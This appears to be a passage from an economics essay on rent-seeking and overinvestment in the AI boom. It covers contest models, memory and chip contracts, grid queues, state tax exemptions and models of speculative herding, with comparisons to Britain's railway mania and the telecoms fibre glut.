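In the standard model of a contest, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in a lottery where people can buy as many tickets as they like. If one rival spends x, the others together spend Y and the prize is R, then

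expected gain = R × x ÷ (x + Y) − x

Spending another dollar pays as long as R × Y ÷ (x + Y)² is greater than 1. If n equal rivals all stop at the point where it no longer pays,

spending by each rival = R × (n − 1) ÷ n²

total spending = R × (n − 1) ÷ n

When four rivals compete for a $100 prize, each spends $18.75, for a total of $75. If one of them spent another dollar, its chance of winning would rise from 25 percent to just under 26 percent, adding only 99 cents to its expected winnings. If it spent a dollar less, it would lose $1.01 in expected winnings.

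| Rivals for a $100 prize | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25.00 | $50 | $25.00 |
| 4 | $18.75 | $75 | $6.25 |
| 10 | $9.00 | $90 | $1.00 |
| 100 | $0.99 | $99 | $0.01 |

Corchón's *The theory of contests* also lets people choose between entering the contest and doing productive work. If each person could earn $6.25 from productive work, four would enter. Together they would spend $75 on the contest and give up $25 in earnings, so the total loss would equal the full $100 value of the prize, as in Krueger's model.

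The formula assumes that rivals value the prize equally, have the same costs, care only about their average gain and choose their spending at the same time. It also assumes that the prize is fixed in size, losers recover nothing and nobody else benefits from the spending.

Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, explain what happens when some of these assumptions change. If the biggest spender is certain to win, two equal rivals together spend the whole $100 on average. Unequal rivals spend less. Under the lottery rule, for example, a company that values the prize at $100 spends $16, and a rival that values it at $25 spends $4. Spending also falls when a group would share the benefit of winning, because each member hopes the others will pay. Tullock noticed that people seem to spend much less on rent-seeking than the size of the available rents would suggest.

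### When competition to produce goes too far

AI companies compete mainly by building better products, which is useful, but they can still spend too much if most of what the winner earns would otherwise have gone to rivals. Suppose a company spends $60 million on a new chatbot and takes in $100 million, of which $80 million comes from customers who used to pay its competitors. The company makes $40 million, but if its competitors' costs hardly fall, the industry is about $40 million worse off. The chatbot is then worth its cost only if it leaves users better off by more than that amount, after what they pay for it.

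The contest model can include useful spending. Suppose that each dollar the four rivals spend adds 50 cents to the $100 prize. Each rival now gets back half of what it spends, so it spends twice as much. Total spending rises to $150 and the prize grows to $175, which leaves the rivals with $25 between them, the same as before. The waste is also still $75, because the $150 they spend adds only $75 to the prize. In this example, making spending more productive does not reduce the waste until each dollar adds at least a dollar of value.

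The model probably overstates the waste in AI, because a company that loses the race can still rent out its data centres, whereas the hours a lobbyist has spent can't be reused. Customers may also gain a great deal that no company captures.

Andrei and Carlin (2023) model how a contest of this kind affects asset prices in *Schumpeterian competition in a Lucas economy*. In their model, people experiment with a new technology and compete for claims on future consumption. This competition exposes the owners of existing assets to too much risk of disruption and makes the technology's future more uncertain. Asset prices can rise and then collapse, and at times investors expect to earn less on risky assets than on safe ones.

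Rational investors can finance a wasteful race. Andrei and Carlin attribute the low returns to hedging. Suppose a share in an AI company is equally likely to pay $200, if AI displaces older businesses, or nothing, if it does not. It pays $100 on average. An investor whose job and savings depend on older businesses might pay $110 for it, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to collect. If AI disappoints, the share becomes worthless, which would look like a burst bubble even though the buyer made no mistake. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence that investors had been foolish.

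### Restrictions on selling chips and machinery

Export controls are a modern counterpart to Krueger's import licences. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department limited sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China, partly because memory was scarce. According to Contrary Research, companies may sell them to China only if the sales do not delay American orders. Permission to export is therefore valuable, so companies have a reason to spend money persuading officials. The controls may still be worth having for national security.

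A restriction can also give rents to companies that never asked for it. Samsung and SK hynix used to sell old machines to cheaper manufacturers when they upgraded their factories. Contrary Research reports that they began storing working machines instead, because they feared American retaliation if the equipment reached companies close to China. With fewer machines in use, less memory reaches the market and every existing producer earns more. The two companies receive part of that rent, but they were not rent-seeking if they stored the machines only to avoid punishment.

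### Long-term memory contracts

Han reports that AI companies and cloud providers sign multi-year memory contracts to secure supply and manage rising costs. Such a contract doesn't necessarily hurt anyone else. In the 100-unit market described earlier, AI companies and ordinary buyers each bought 50 units at $15. If the AI companies had signed a contract for their 50 units at that price, ordinary buyers would still have bought the other 50 at $15.

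Now suppose the AI companies contract for 70 units, in case they need more. Ordinary buyers compete for the remaining 30, and the price rises to $17. The 20 units that ordinary buyers give up were worth $320 to them. If the AI companies use those units, they get about $250 of value, so about $70 is lost. If the units sit in a warehouse, the whole $320 is lost for as long as they stay there. Reselling the units would avoid the loss, so contracts that forbid resale deserve more suspicion.

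Contracts also shift risk to buyers without them. If 70 of the 100 units are under contract and a factory fault reduces supply by five, the other buyers lose five of their 30 units, or 17 percent. Without contracts, all buyers would have shared the shortage. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, reports that the imbalance between supply and demand will worsen in 2027 as memory makers continue to sign long-term agreements. Protection against shortages is valuable to an AI company because a missing memory chip can leave a much more expensive processor idle.

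The best defence of these contracts is that they help pay for new factories. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and will earn $36 billion if the boom lasts or $6 billion if it ends, with equal odds. It earns $21 billion on average, but a cautious bank might lend only the $6 billion that the factory is sure to earn. If a customer guarantees payments of $21 billion whatever happens, the bank can lend almost the full cost. The customer gets cheaper memory if the boom lasts, and once the factory opens, the extra output also lowers prices for buyers without contracts.

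This defence applies best to contracts for output from factories not yet built. Until the main new factories open, probably in 2028 or later, most chips delivered under contract will come from existing factories. For those chips, a contract mainly determines who gets them and how buyer and seller divide the rent. It may still encourage investment indirectly if it makes memory a safer business.

A company as profitable as Micron has the cash to build a factory, but fear of a glut may hold it back. A guarantee could persuade it to build by reducing that fear, but only for a limited time. If a customer signs a five-year contract in late 2026 and the factory opens in late 2028, the contract covers only the first three years of production. It also protects the maker only if the customer can still pay after an AI slump.

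### OpenAI's wafer deals

The deals that OpenAI announced with Samsung and SK hynix in October 2025 are harder to judge. Contrary Research describes them as agreements to buy unfinished wafers, which the manufacturers could later turn into high-bandwidth memory or ordinary DRAM. This flexibility is useful to a company that does not know which kind it will need.

The target of 900,000 wafers a month is 69 percent of what the two suppliers could make in February 2026. Unless they build new factories, they could meet it only by cutting off most of their other customers. The deals could increase supply without taking anything from existing buyers if the suppliers add enough capacity.

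Contrary Research estimates that OpenAI needs less than 30 percent of the wafers to supply a planned 10-gigawatt group of data centres. It speculates that OpenAI may want to keep memory scarce so that people cannot run AI models on their own devices and have to keep paying for models in the cloud.

The estimate assumes about three million circuit boards that each need half a wafer, but it gives the total as three million wafers instead of 1.5 million. Correcting this error reduces OpenAI's apparent need to about 14 percent of a year's purchases and makes the surplus look even larger. But the calculation compares one project's needs with a rate of purchases that the suppliers may not reach until 2029, and by then OpenAI may have other projects.

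Cornering the market would also be extremely expensive. At third-quarter 2026 prices, 40 percent of the world's DRAM would cost about $320 billion a year, far more than Amazon's entire capital budget. Unfinished wafers would cost less, and prices may fall by 2029, but leaving most of the memory unused would still waste an enormous sum. OpenAI would bear that cost alone, but every other company that sells AI through the cloud would share the benefit.

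Reserving memory to slow down another AI company would need fewer wafers and is more plausible. A useful test is whether the purchase would still be profitable if it did not harm rivals. The purchase passes if OpenAI uses the wafers or buys them as a reasonable precaution. If the extra wafers are profitable only because a competitor goes without, OpenAI is spending money to capture that competitor's profits. The published facts about the deals do not show which is true.

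### Requests to connect to the grid

Developers can make electricity look scarcer without buying anything. If requesting a grid connection costs little, they may request more capacity than they need, much as the manufacturers Krueger described expanded partly idle factories to get more import licences.

A utility with 1,000 megawatts to spare might divide it in proportion to requests. If four developers need 400 megawatts each and request that amount, each gets 250. If one of them requests 800 instead, it gets 400 and the others get 200 each. If all four request 800, each gets 250 again, but the utility receives requests for 3,200 megawatts when the real need is 1,600.

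When a utility serves applicants in the order they apply, developers have a reason to apply early and in several places. A duplicate request may be sensible insurance for a company that cannot tell which site will get power first. It may also come from a speculator who hopes to sell a place in the queue to someone with an actual project. Speculators can do useful work by finding sites and obtaining permits, but holding a place in the queue does not increase the supply of electricity.

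Engineers have to study each request, so genuine projects may wait longer. The larger danger is that utilities build for customers who never arrive. Duplicate requests may explain part of the recent fall in PJM utilities' forecasts of demand from large users, but developers may also have cancelled real projects.

A deposit can separate serious developers from speculators. Suppose a connection is worth $50 million to anyone who builds a data centre, and the utility keeps a $6 million deposit if the developer does not build. A speculator with a 10 percent chance of building expects to gain $5 million from the connection and lose $5.4 million, so it does not apply. A developer with a 90 percent chance expects to gain $45 million and lose $0.6 million. A deposit is also less wasteful than a long application form, because a forfeited deposit can reduce other customers' bills, while time spent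 on forms is lost.

### Tax exemptions and competition between states

Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. A 200-megawatt campus contains about $5.6 billion of computing equipment, so an exemption from a 6 percent tax is worth $336 million, and the owner saves again when it replaces the servers. If the campus employs 200 people permanently, the exemption on the initial equipment costs the state about $1.7 million per job.

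The tax saving is a transfer from taxpayers to the company, but lobbying, consulting and building in the wrong place use up resources. If a campus would cost $30 million less to build and run in Ohio, but Virginia offers a tax break worth $50 million more than Ohio's, the company will choose Virginia and $30 million in resources will be wasted. If both states offer the same exemption, the company will build in Ohio anyway, and both states will have given up revenue without changing where it builds. Each state may still feel unable to stop offering the exemption while the other continues.

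A tax exemption can lead companies to build data centres they would not otherwise have built. In this example, it saves about 4 percent of the campus's cost, which might be enough to make a marginal project profitable. But when chips are scarce, an exemption in one state mainly affects where companies install them. If every state offers one, demand for chips rises and some of the tax saving goes to chip makers through higher prices.

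Not all lobbying is rent-seeking. A company may be trying to remove a tax that would discourage useful investment, or to give lawmakers information they lack. The waste is also hard to measure. Hillman and Long point out that outsiders rarely see what companies spend on influence, and that winners usually attribute their success to their own competence. Companies may spend less than the prize would suggest, because an exemption for all data centres also benefits competitors that did not pay for the lobbying.

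Tullock thought politicians in democracies often help a favoured group in wasteful ways because voters would object to a direct payment. In one of his examples, a city keeps nearly empty buses running to provide income for the drivers, though paying them to stay at home would be cheaper. A sales-tax exemption is similarly less conspicuous than a cheque for $336 million. If states had to publish what each exemption cost and what they got in return, voters could judge more easily whether it was worth the money.

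## Why speculative booms can overbid for scarce inputs

An AI company can pay too much for memory because it overestimates what the memory will earn, even if it isn't trying to take anything from a rival. In the 100-unit market described earlier, AI companies buy 50 units at $15 because they expect $1,062.50 of value from them, and the buyers they displace give up $625 of value. If the units produce only half the expected value, $531.25, the economy is $93.75 worse off than if the AI companies had not bought them.

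Changes in surplus compared with the market before the AI companies arrive, in dollars:

| Share of expected value that arrives | Ordinary buyers | Sellers | AI investors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −375 | +500 | +312.50 | +437.50 |
| 80% | −375 | +500 | +100 | +225 |
| 65% | −375 | +500 | −59 | +66 |
| 50% | −375 | +500 | −218.75 | −93.75 |

The economy breaks even if about 59 percent of the expected value is realized, but AI investors break even only at about 71 percent. Between those two figures, investors lose money on purchases that benefit the economy, because part of what they paid went to sellers as rent. Heavy losses among AI investors would therefore not prove that a boom had wasted resources.

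The waste comes from putting the units to a worse use, which can happen without any rise in price. Suppose the government moved the same 50 units from ordinary buyers to AI companies at the old price of $10. If the AI projects produced half their expected value, the economy would still lose $93.75. Ordinary buyers would lose only $125, sellers would gain nothing, and AI investors would make a profit of $31.25. At the higher market price, the investors would lose money on their mistake, but laptop buyers would also pay more for the memory they still get.

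With a correct forecast, the AI companies would have bought about 17 units at $11.67, and the economy would have gained $31. The mistake therefore costs the economy $125. AI investors lose $236 because of it and ordinary buyers lose $222, while sellers gain $333.

If sellers could make any number of units for $10 each, the price would not rise and ordinary buyers would lose nothing. The AI companies would buy 70 units, and if half the expected value materialized, their investors would bear the entire $43.75 loss.

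### Why many companies make the same mistake

*Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) shows how rational investors can err in the same direction, so that their errors don't partly cancel as independent ones would. In the paper's model, nobody knows how productive a new technology is, and each investor combines private information with what others are doing. If the technology is poor but the early information is too favourable, investors take heavy investment as a sign of quality and invest more, until the boom ends in a crash.

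Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad, and each company runs a test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. Companies decide one after another, and each sees earlier decisions but not earlier test results. If the first two invest, the third should invest even if its own test is unfavourable, because two favourable results outweigh its one unfavourable result. Every later company reasons the same way. When the technology is bad, there is a 9 percent chance that the first two tests are both wrong and everyone invests.

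The stock market can strengthen the effect. In the model in *Wall Street and Silicon Valley* (Angeletos, Lorenzoni and Pavan, 2007), shareholders treat high investment as good news about profits, so share prices rise, which encourages companies to invest more. Investment then responds too much to shared errors and too little to real changes in profitability. A rising memory price could mislead people in a similar way if they assume that the buyers are well informed.

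Hotels offer some evidence, since they are easy to compare and last a long time. Povel, Sertsios and colleagues, in *Boom and Gloom*, find that US hotels built during construction booms do worse than otherwise similar hotels. When the boom was local, the difference lasts for decades. This fits herding better than a brief glut, whose effects should fade as demand catches up.

In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (2022), Haddad, Ho and Loualiche study more than a million patents and find that during bubbles, an innovation raises its creator's share price by 40 percent more than later results justify. Competitors' share prices hardly move, even though the innovation hurts their profits. The researchers attribute this to investors disagreeing about which firms will succeed. If each investor buys shares in a different favourite, the companies' combined value can be too high even when nobody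 is too optimistic about the technology as a whole.

### Investing to avoid being outbid later

People can also overinvest in a technology when they know the odds. DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer (2007), in *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, model cautious investors who will later compete to buy the same goods. If the technology succeeds, those who invested will be rich and will push up prices, so those who stayed out will be able to buy less with the same money. "Investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich," DeMarzo says in a Stanford Graduate School of Business account of the work, *Research* (2007), which gives houses and day care as examples of such goods.

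Suppose a town has slightly more savers than homes for sale. Each saver has $100,000, cannot borrow, and would spend all of it on a home. A new technology requires a $10,000 stake. It has a one in eight chance of paying $64,000 and otherwise pays nothing, so the average payout is $8,000 and the expected return is minus 20 percent. If nearly everyone invests, the price of a home follows their wealth:

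| | Technology fails (7 in 8) | Technology succeeds (1 in 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a home | $90,000 | $154,000 |
| Saver who invested | Almost certainly gets a home, with no cash left | Almost certainly gets a home, with no cash left |
| Saver who did not invest | Gets a home and keeps $10,000 | Gets no home and keeps $100,000 |

By investing, a saver gives up $10,000 with a probability of 87.5% and $100,000 with a probability of 12.5%, or $21,250 on average. In return, the saver's chance of getting a home rises from 87.5% to nearly 100%. Investing is therefore worthwhile for anyone who values a home at more than about $170,000, which may include someone who can't borrow.

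The savers invest only because their neighbours do. If nobody else invested, homes would cost $100,000, and someone who staked $10,000 would miss out on a home seven times out of eight.

Nobody would invest in a safe project that turned $10,000 into $8,000, since a saver who kept the $10,000 would always be richer than neighbours who invested. A cautious saver can end up much poorer than those neighbours only if the technology is risky. DeMarzo and colleagues likewise find that overinvestment increases with risk, which may help explain why booms form around new technologies.

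The savers in this example would spend everything on a home anyway, so the sellers bear the loss. They receive $98,000 per home on average, compared with $100,000 if nobody had invested. Both sides would prefer to agree on a price in advance. If sellers promised homes today for $99,000, savers would keep $1,000 each and have no reason to gamble, and sellers would receive $1,000 more per home than they average when savers gamble.

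DeMarzo and colleagues' result depends on such agreements being hard to make, because people cannot freely trade what they will own in the future. A student, for instance, can't sell today the nursing work they will do in ten years. An earlier paper, *Diversification as a public good* by DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, traces the problem to borrowing limits. If the technology succeeds, the student will earn more as a nurse because rich neighbours will compete for care. The student might want to sell them part of that future gain now, but has no money to put up and cannot borrow against future wages. The neighbours buy risky shares instead, and everyone can end up worse off than necessary.

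A third model, from DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer's *Relative wealth concerns and financial bubbles*, is closer to the market for processors. In it, people compete over future investment opportunities. A company might fear, for example, that it will be too poor to buy the equipment for its next project if AI succeeds. Investors therefore crowd into risky securities, which raises prices and lowers expected returns.

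Laboratory experiments support part of this account. In *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets*, Schoenberg and Haruvy ran 14 markets in which eight to ten people traded a share over 15 periods. The share paid an average of 24 cents a period, so everyone could work out that it was worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each payment. Traders saw the best performer's account in half the markets and the worst performer's in the other half. When they saw the best performer's account, prices were higher on average, rose further above the share's value, and stayed above it for longer.

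The experiment shows that comparison with richer people can raise prices, perhaps because people dislike falling behind. It does not show that traders were protecting their ability to buy something, because they had no scarce good to compete for later and earned nothing extra for beating the others. An earlier experiment by James and Isaac, which Schoenberg and Haruvy describe, came closer to testing this by paying traders for above-average performance. Prices then failed to settle at the share's expected value even when the traders were experienced.

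### Building too much because machines are easy to sell

*Inefficient Investment Waves* (He and Kondor, 2016) models companies that build too much equipment when it is expensive and scrap too much when it is cheap, because of what they can earn by selling it to one another. An earlier version with the same title (He and Kondor, 2012) contains a small numerical example.

Each firm starts with one machine and some cash. It can turn two units of cash into another machine, or scrap a machine for half a unit of cash. It must decide before it knows which of two opportunities it will get. Half the firms will be able to make three units of goods from each machine. The other half will have a new idea that turns each unit of cash into three units of goods, but no use for machines. The two groups then trade, and every machine and every unit of cash ends up with a firm that can use it.

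A machine and a unit of cash are therefore each worth three units of goods to the economy. Building a machine uses two units of cash, so it replaces six units of goods with three. Scrapping a machine replaces three units of goods with one and a half. The firms would produce the most if they neither built nor scrapped machines.

Now suppose each firm starts with four units of cash. If nobody builds, there are four units of cash for every machine, so a machine sells for four. A firm considering whether to build one compares two averages:

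value of a machine = ½ × 3 + ½ × (4 × 3) = 7.5

value of two units of cash = ½ × (2 × 3) + ½ × (2 ÷ 4 × 3) = 3.75

In the first line, the firm either uses the machine or sells it for four units of cash and invests the cash in its idea. In the second, it either invests its cash or buys half a machine. Building a machine looks twice as good as holding cash, so firms build until the price of a machine falls to two units.

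The high price transfers money from the buyer to the seller. Every firm is equally likely to buy or sell, so the firms as a group gain nothing from it. But each can hope to profit by holding more machines and less cash than the others. In a slump, when cash is scarce and machines are cheap, the same reasoning leads firms to scrap useful machines.

| Per firm | Boom (starts with 4 units of cash) | Slump (starts with 0.25 units of cash) |
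|---|---|---|
| Machines after building or scrapping | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Cash after building or scrapping | 3 | 0.375 |
| Average output | 13.5 | 3.375 |
| Output if nobody built or scrapped | 15 | 3.75 |

In both cases, the firms lose a tenth of their output, even though every machine ends up with the firm that can use it best and nobody has made a forecasting error.

The 2016 version adds random income and repair costs, so firms also need cash to get through bad times. With one set of parameter values, firms start building machines when they hold 3.14 units of cash per machine, while a planner would wait until they held 4.03. They start scrapping machines when cash falls to 1.13 units per machine, while a planner would wait until it ran out. In this model, firms always scrap too much in slumps, but they build too much in booms only under some conditions.

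The missing contract is insurance between firms. Before learning what opportunities they would have, firms could agree that those who gained from the later price of machines would compensate those who lost. But nobody can check what kind of opportunity a firm has received, so each would claim to be the kind that gets paid. A firm could also keep a machine it cannot use and let another firm run it in return for a share of the output, but this fails if the other firm can disappear with the output.

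This effect can occur without any borrowing, unlike the collateral externalities discussed earlier. But He and Kondor find that borrowing against machines can make the effect worse, because it tends to raise a machine's private value by more than its value to the economy.

### Why help in a slump can make the next boom worse

Since companies scrap too many machines in a slump, a government might want to keep machine prices up. But companies that expect this help will build more during the boom. Suppose a machine costs $100 to build and will sell next year for $130 if the boom continues or $50 if it ends, with equal odds. The average is $90, so a company that plans to sell does not build. If the government promises that the price will not fall below $80, the average rises to $105 and the company builds.

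A promised price floor may still save useful machines in the slump. He and Kondor find that a floor set too high can leave firms worse off in both booms and slumps, because even during a slump they foresee the overbuilding that will follow. A well-chosen floor can make them better off in both.

Limiting investment in booms is risky. It helps in models where the only problem is that falling prices tighten borrowing constraints, but in He and Kondor's model it can lead firms to hoard even more cash in a slump and may leave them worse off throughout the cycle.

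### Inputs that companies buy from outside suppliers

He and Kondor assume that firms can build as many machines as they like at a constant cost. AI companies cannot do this when memory is scarce. If they want more computing equipment because its resale price is high, they bid up the price of memory, and much of the extra money goes to memory makers as rent. The economy loses output only to the extent that the higher bids take memory away from better uses.

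In the 100-unit market, suppose a fifth of what AI companies are willing to pay for each unit reflects profits they hope to make from one another, and the rest reflects useful output. They still buy 50 units, when 40 would be best. The total gain is $225 instead of $240, so the overbidding wastes only $15. But the waste grows faster than the share of the bid that reflects these profits. If that share were half, the waste would be $125, the same as when half the expected value does not materialize.

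He and Kondor's model also requires companies to trade the scarce asset among themselves. It therefore fits data centres and computing capacity, which AI companies can sell or rent to each other, better than new memory from Samsung or Micron. A cloud company that uses memory until it wears out has little reason to care about the memory's resale price. The model is more relevant if the company expects to rent the finished servers to competitors during a shortage.

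DeMarzo and colleagues' argument applies when people cannot secure the scarce good in advance. Large memory buyers can do this by signing multi-year supply contracts. A laptop maker too small to get such a contract could buy shares in Micron, which would probably gain if AI succeeded and memory stayed expensive. The shares could fall for other reasons, and the laptop maker may need its cash elsewhere, but buying them is a more direct hedge than investing in an AI company that is likely to fail.

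The argument applies better to skilled labor. A university cannot hire researchers who have not yet chosen their field, and a family that hopes to live near AI companies' offices can rarely lock in a house price ten years ahead. Such universities and families have a reason to hold AI shares, even at a poor expected return, as a hedge against higher wages and house prices. If enough of them do, AI companies can raise money cheaply and bid more for memory, electricity and electricians.

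Forecasting errors are the most general explanation for overbidding because they can affect any input, even when no contract is missing. A long-term contract can even prolong their effect. A company that discovers its mistake after a month can stop buying on the open market, but if it has signed a five-year contract, it may have to keep taking chips it does not need.

### Knowledge spillovers and the case for manias

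A boom may also partly correct underinvestment in innovation. When a company invents something, other people often copy it, build on it or learn from its failure without paying. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, argues that these spillovers make the return on innovation to society several times the return to the innovator. Private investors therefore usually put too little money into innovation. Manias that flood fashionable technologies with money may make up part of the shortfall, and economies that tolerate manias may do better even though the last investors to join earn little.

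Suppose a project costs $100, pays its investors $90 and gives other people knowledge worth $40. Investors with accurate forecasts would reject it, but investors caught up in a mania might fund it, which would leave the economy $30 better off.

Spillovers could also offset the loss in the 100-unit market. When half the expected value arrives, the economy is $93.75 short of breaking even. The AI companies' units produce $531.25, so about 18 cents of free benefit to others per dollar of output would cover the shortfall. But laptops can produce spillovers too, when students learn on them or small companies use them to design new products. If memory in laptops also generated 18 cents of free benefit per dollar, AI would have to generate about 39 cents for the economy to break even.

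Morck's argument is weaker when inputs are scarce, because much of the extra money goes into higher prices and pay, as Goolsbee found for scientists. An AI mania could also make it harder to innovate in other fields, because a company developing batteries, for example, may need the same engineers and computers. Private investment is too low only if spillovers outweigh the profits that innovators take from their rivals.

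A government that wanted more innovation could instead pay for research that others are free to use, which would direct money towards knowledge better than a general rush to buy chips. One advantage of a mania is that officials don't have to choose projects, and the rents it creates can help pay for new memory factories. If those factories open after AI demand has fallen, their owners will lose money but laptop buyers will get cheap memory.

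## Railways, telecoms and cryptocurrency mining

Earlier booms show who pays when a surge of investment pushes up the price of an input, and who benefits if a glut follows. British railways in the 1840s, telecoms networks in the late 1990s and cryptocurrency mining since about 2017 differed considerably in which inputs were scarce, how far their prices rose, which other buyers went without, who kept the rent and what remained afterwards.

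### Britain's railway mania

British railway companies invested £5 million in 1844 and £44 million, or 7.3 percent of GDP, in 1847. Nearly all the money came from private individuals, among them Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko 2010). In 1846, Parliament authorised 4,538 miles of new line, almost twice the length in service nationwide a year earlier.

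Iron prices swung most sharply. In April 1845 Scottish ironmasters agreed to charge 110 shillings a ton for pig iron, but eager buyers were paying 120 (Campbell 1955, *Developments in the Scottish Pig Iron Trade, 1844–1848*). By July it was available for 60 shillings, while the ironmasters were still asking 80. They had to cut their price to 65 in August.

Railway construction was still growing fast when the price of iron halved, and did not peak until 1847. The high price in spring 1845 was therefore probably due more to speculators trading iron than to a shortage of iron for rails. Supply could also grow, as Scotland's annual output of pig iron had risen from 37,000 tons in 1830 to more than 300,000 tons by the mid-1840s. The rent on iron went to those who sold that spring, and lasted only a few months.

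Labourers were easier to find. Railway builders employed 172,000 people a year between 1845 and 1849, but the history blogger richardjohnbr (2008) describes the late 1840s as a time of depression, when the builders' wages supported demand in the rest of the economy. James Wilson, the founder of *The Economist*, predicted in 1845 that railway companies would have to offer higher wages, but a builder who hires unemployed people has less need to outbid other employers.

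Engineers were much scarcer, at least briefly. Companies had to submit their plans to the government by 30 November 1845, and that autumn promoters woke engineering students in the middle of the night to recruit them. A few years earlier, the president of the Institution of Civil Engineers had doubted that Britain would have enough work for the profession. The number of civil engineers quadrupled between 1841 and 1851, so any extra pay for experience was a quasi-rent.

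Landowners had a stronger position, because a railway needs every field on its route. Suppose a field is worth £1,000 to a farmer, and going round it would cost the railway £5,000. The owner can ask for almost £5,000, and everything above £1,000 is economic rent. This rent comes mostly from the power to block the line, so it is closer to monopoly rent than to Ricardian rent. Parliament could force owners to sell, but landowners dominated it. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) describes how directors set aside shares for landowners who might otherwise oppose a line.

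The new railways cost 50 to 100 percent more than promoters had promised. Poor forecasts and permanently expensive land explain the overruns better than a temporary rise in input prices. Construction costs did not fall after the mania, when iron was cheap, and engineers had also underestimated costs by about half in the 1830s.

### Did the railways take credit from everyone else?

People at the time worried more about credit than about any other input. British government bonds paid about 3 percent, while people in the railway industry hoped for profits of 10 percent or more. In 1847 James Morrison, a wealthy merchant and member of Parliament, asked how manufacturers could carry on if railway companies offered lenders higher interest than manufacturers could.

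*Railway Mania* explains that investors could pay for their shares in instalments. Share prices peaked in mid-1845, but companies kept demanding instalments for years, whether or not shareholders still believed in the project. The demand for money was therefore greatest in 1847, when Britain was also paying for food imports after bad harvests. The financial panic that autumn ended only after the government told the Bank of England to ignore a legal limit and provide more money.

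Odlyzko gives yearly figures for railway investment and for all investment, and subtracting one from the other shows what happened elsewhere:

| Millions of pounds | 1844 | 1845 | 1846 | 1847 | 1848 | 1849 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway investment | 5 | 13 | 30 | 44 | 33 | 25 |
| Other investment | 25 | 33 | 39 | 44 | 38 | 35 |

Railway investment and other investment rose and fell together, which suggests that railways did not simply take money from other projects. A 20 percent rise in wholesale prices accounts for some of the increase up to 1847, and other investment might have grown even faster without the mania. But the economy was recovering from a depression in 1844, so it had idle resources. Yearly totals could still hide a severe squeeze on manufacturers during the panic.

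The railways were short of credit too. According to one contemporary estimate, they would have spent about £64 million in 1847, £20 million more than they did, if they had been able to raise money as easily as usual.

By the end of 1849, an index of railway shares had fallen 64 percent from its 1845 peak. Britain was left with a network about three times as long as before. Passenger numbers rose from 24.7 million in 1842 to 72.9 million in 1850 and 153.5 million in 1860, according to UMass Dartmouth's *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900* (2018). Even after investors' losses, fares still had to cover running costs and some return to shareholders.

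### Fibre, servers and radio spectrum

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies built long-distance fibre networks across the United States, which Odlyzko estimates cost around $100 billion. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but executives at WorldCom, one of the largest network owners, claimed it was doubling every 100 days. Over three years, the actual rate would multiply traffic by eight and the claimed rate by almost 2,000.

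Fibre and optical parts ran short in 2000, but their makers could expand production. Corning, the largest fibre manufacturer, built more capacity, and better optical equipment let each fibre carry many more signals at once. Within about a year there was a glut. Few buyers outside the telecoms industry wanted long-distance fibre, so the shortage mainly hurt rival network builders.

Internet start-ups also competed for servers. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* describes how they spent much of their venture capital on Sun Microsystems machines, which were almost too expensive for the biggest websites. Yahoo switched to ordinary PC hardware, and Google built its whole system on it. These cheap substitutes limited what Sun could charge, much as steel tools limit the value of the meteoric stones in Marshall's example.

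Banks, manufacturers and other employers also needed the engineers and programmers the boom attracted. Congress increased the supply with laws in 1998 and 2000 that raised the yearly limit on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers from 65,000 to 195,000. Many employees took part of their pay in stock options, and those who had not cashed them in before the crash often received much less than they had expected.

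Radio spectrum comes closest to Ricardo's land. European governments auctioned licences for third-generation mobile phones, and Britain's auction in 2000 raised £22.5 billion. Nobody can make more spectrum, so most of the price was a scarcity rent, which went to taxpayers. (Some of it may have been monopoly rent, since governments limited the number of licences.)

Odlyzko treats the fibre networks and the spectrum auctions as the two largest investment disasters of the internet bubble. They affected the economy differently. Laying fibre used labour and materials that could have produced something else. Overpaying for spectrum licences mostly moved money from shareholders to governments, although it may also have left phone companies with less to spend on their networks.

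### How a glut helps later buyers

After the crash, most of the new fibre carried no traffic, and the price of long-distance capacity fell by more than 90 percent on some routes. Later internet companies gained from the lower prices without having paid for the overbuilding, which is a positive pecuniary externality.

Suppose investors build a network for $100 million and expect a 10 percent return, or $10 million a year. A glut then cuts their profit to $2 million a year. At a 10 percent return the network is now worth $20 million, so they have lost $80 million. If customers buy the same amount as expected, they pay $8 million a year less than the investors had counted on. That saving is also worth $80 million, and the investors have in effect paid for it. Customers who use more because the price is low benefit further, and their extra use costs almost nothing to provide while there is spare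 fibre.

Stratechery attributes cheap internet access partly to the bankruptcy of the companies that laid the fibre, which left the fibre "basically" free. The glut of fibre probably lowered prices more than the bankruptcies did. A new owner without debts will still charge whatever customers are willing to pay, and an owner deep in debt will accept any price above running costs rather than leave the fibre unused. Bankruptcy helps mainly by transferring a network to an owner who can afford to maintain and improve it.

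### The case for useful bubbles

The economist Carlota Perez argued in a 2002 book that speculation funds the infrastructure of a new technology in an "installation phase", and that other businesses put the infrastructure to use after a crash. On this view, the investors who lost money on railways and fibre funded networks that more cautious investors would have built much later or not at all.

In a passage from their book *Boom* that Stratechery quotes, Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue that a bubble also helps people coordinate, because each investment makes others less risky. For example, internet providers made it more attractive to start online shops, which in turn gave people a reason to go online. They distinguish such bubbles, which form around expectations of a future very different from the past, from more harmful ones such as the subprime mortgage bubble.

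Suppose an internet provider and an online shop would each cost $10 million to set up. Each earns $15 million if both exist and nothing if only one does. If neither founder expects the other to invest, neither business will open. If a wave of optimism persuades both to invest, each gains $5 million. Scitovsky was addressing a similar problem when he described how new steel mills raise carmakers' profits.

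This argument supports investing in complementary projects, but not in a fourth fibre line beside three half-empty ones. Investors tend to fund both during a mania.

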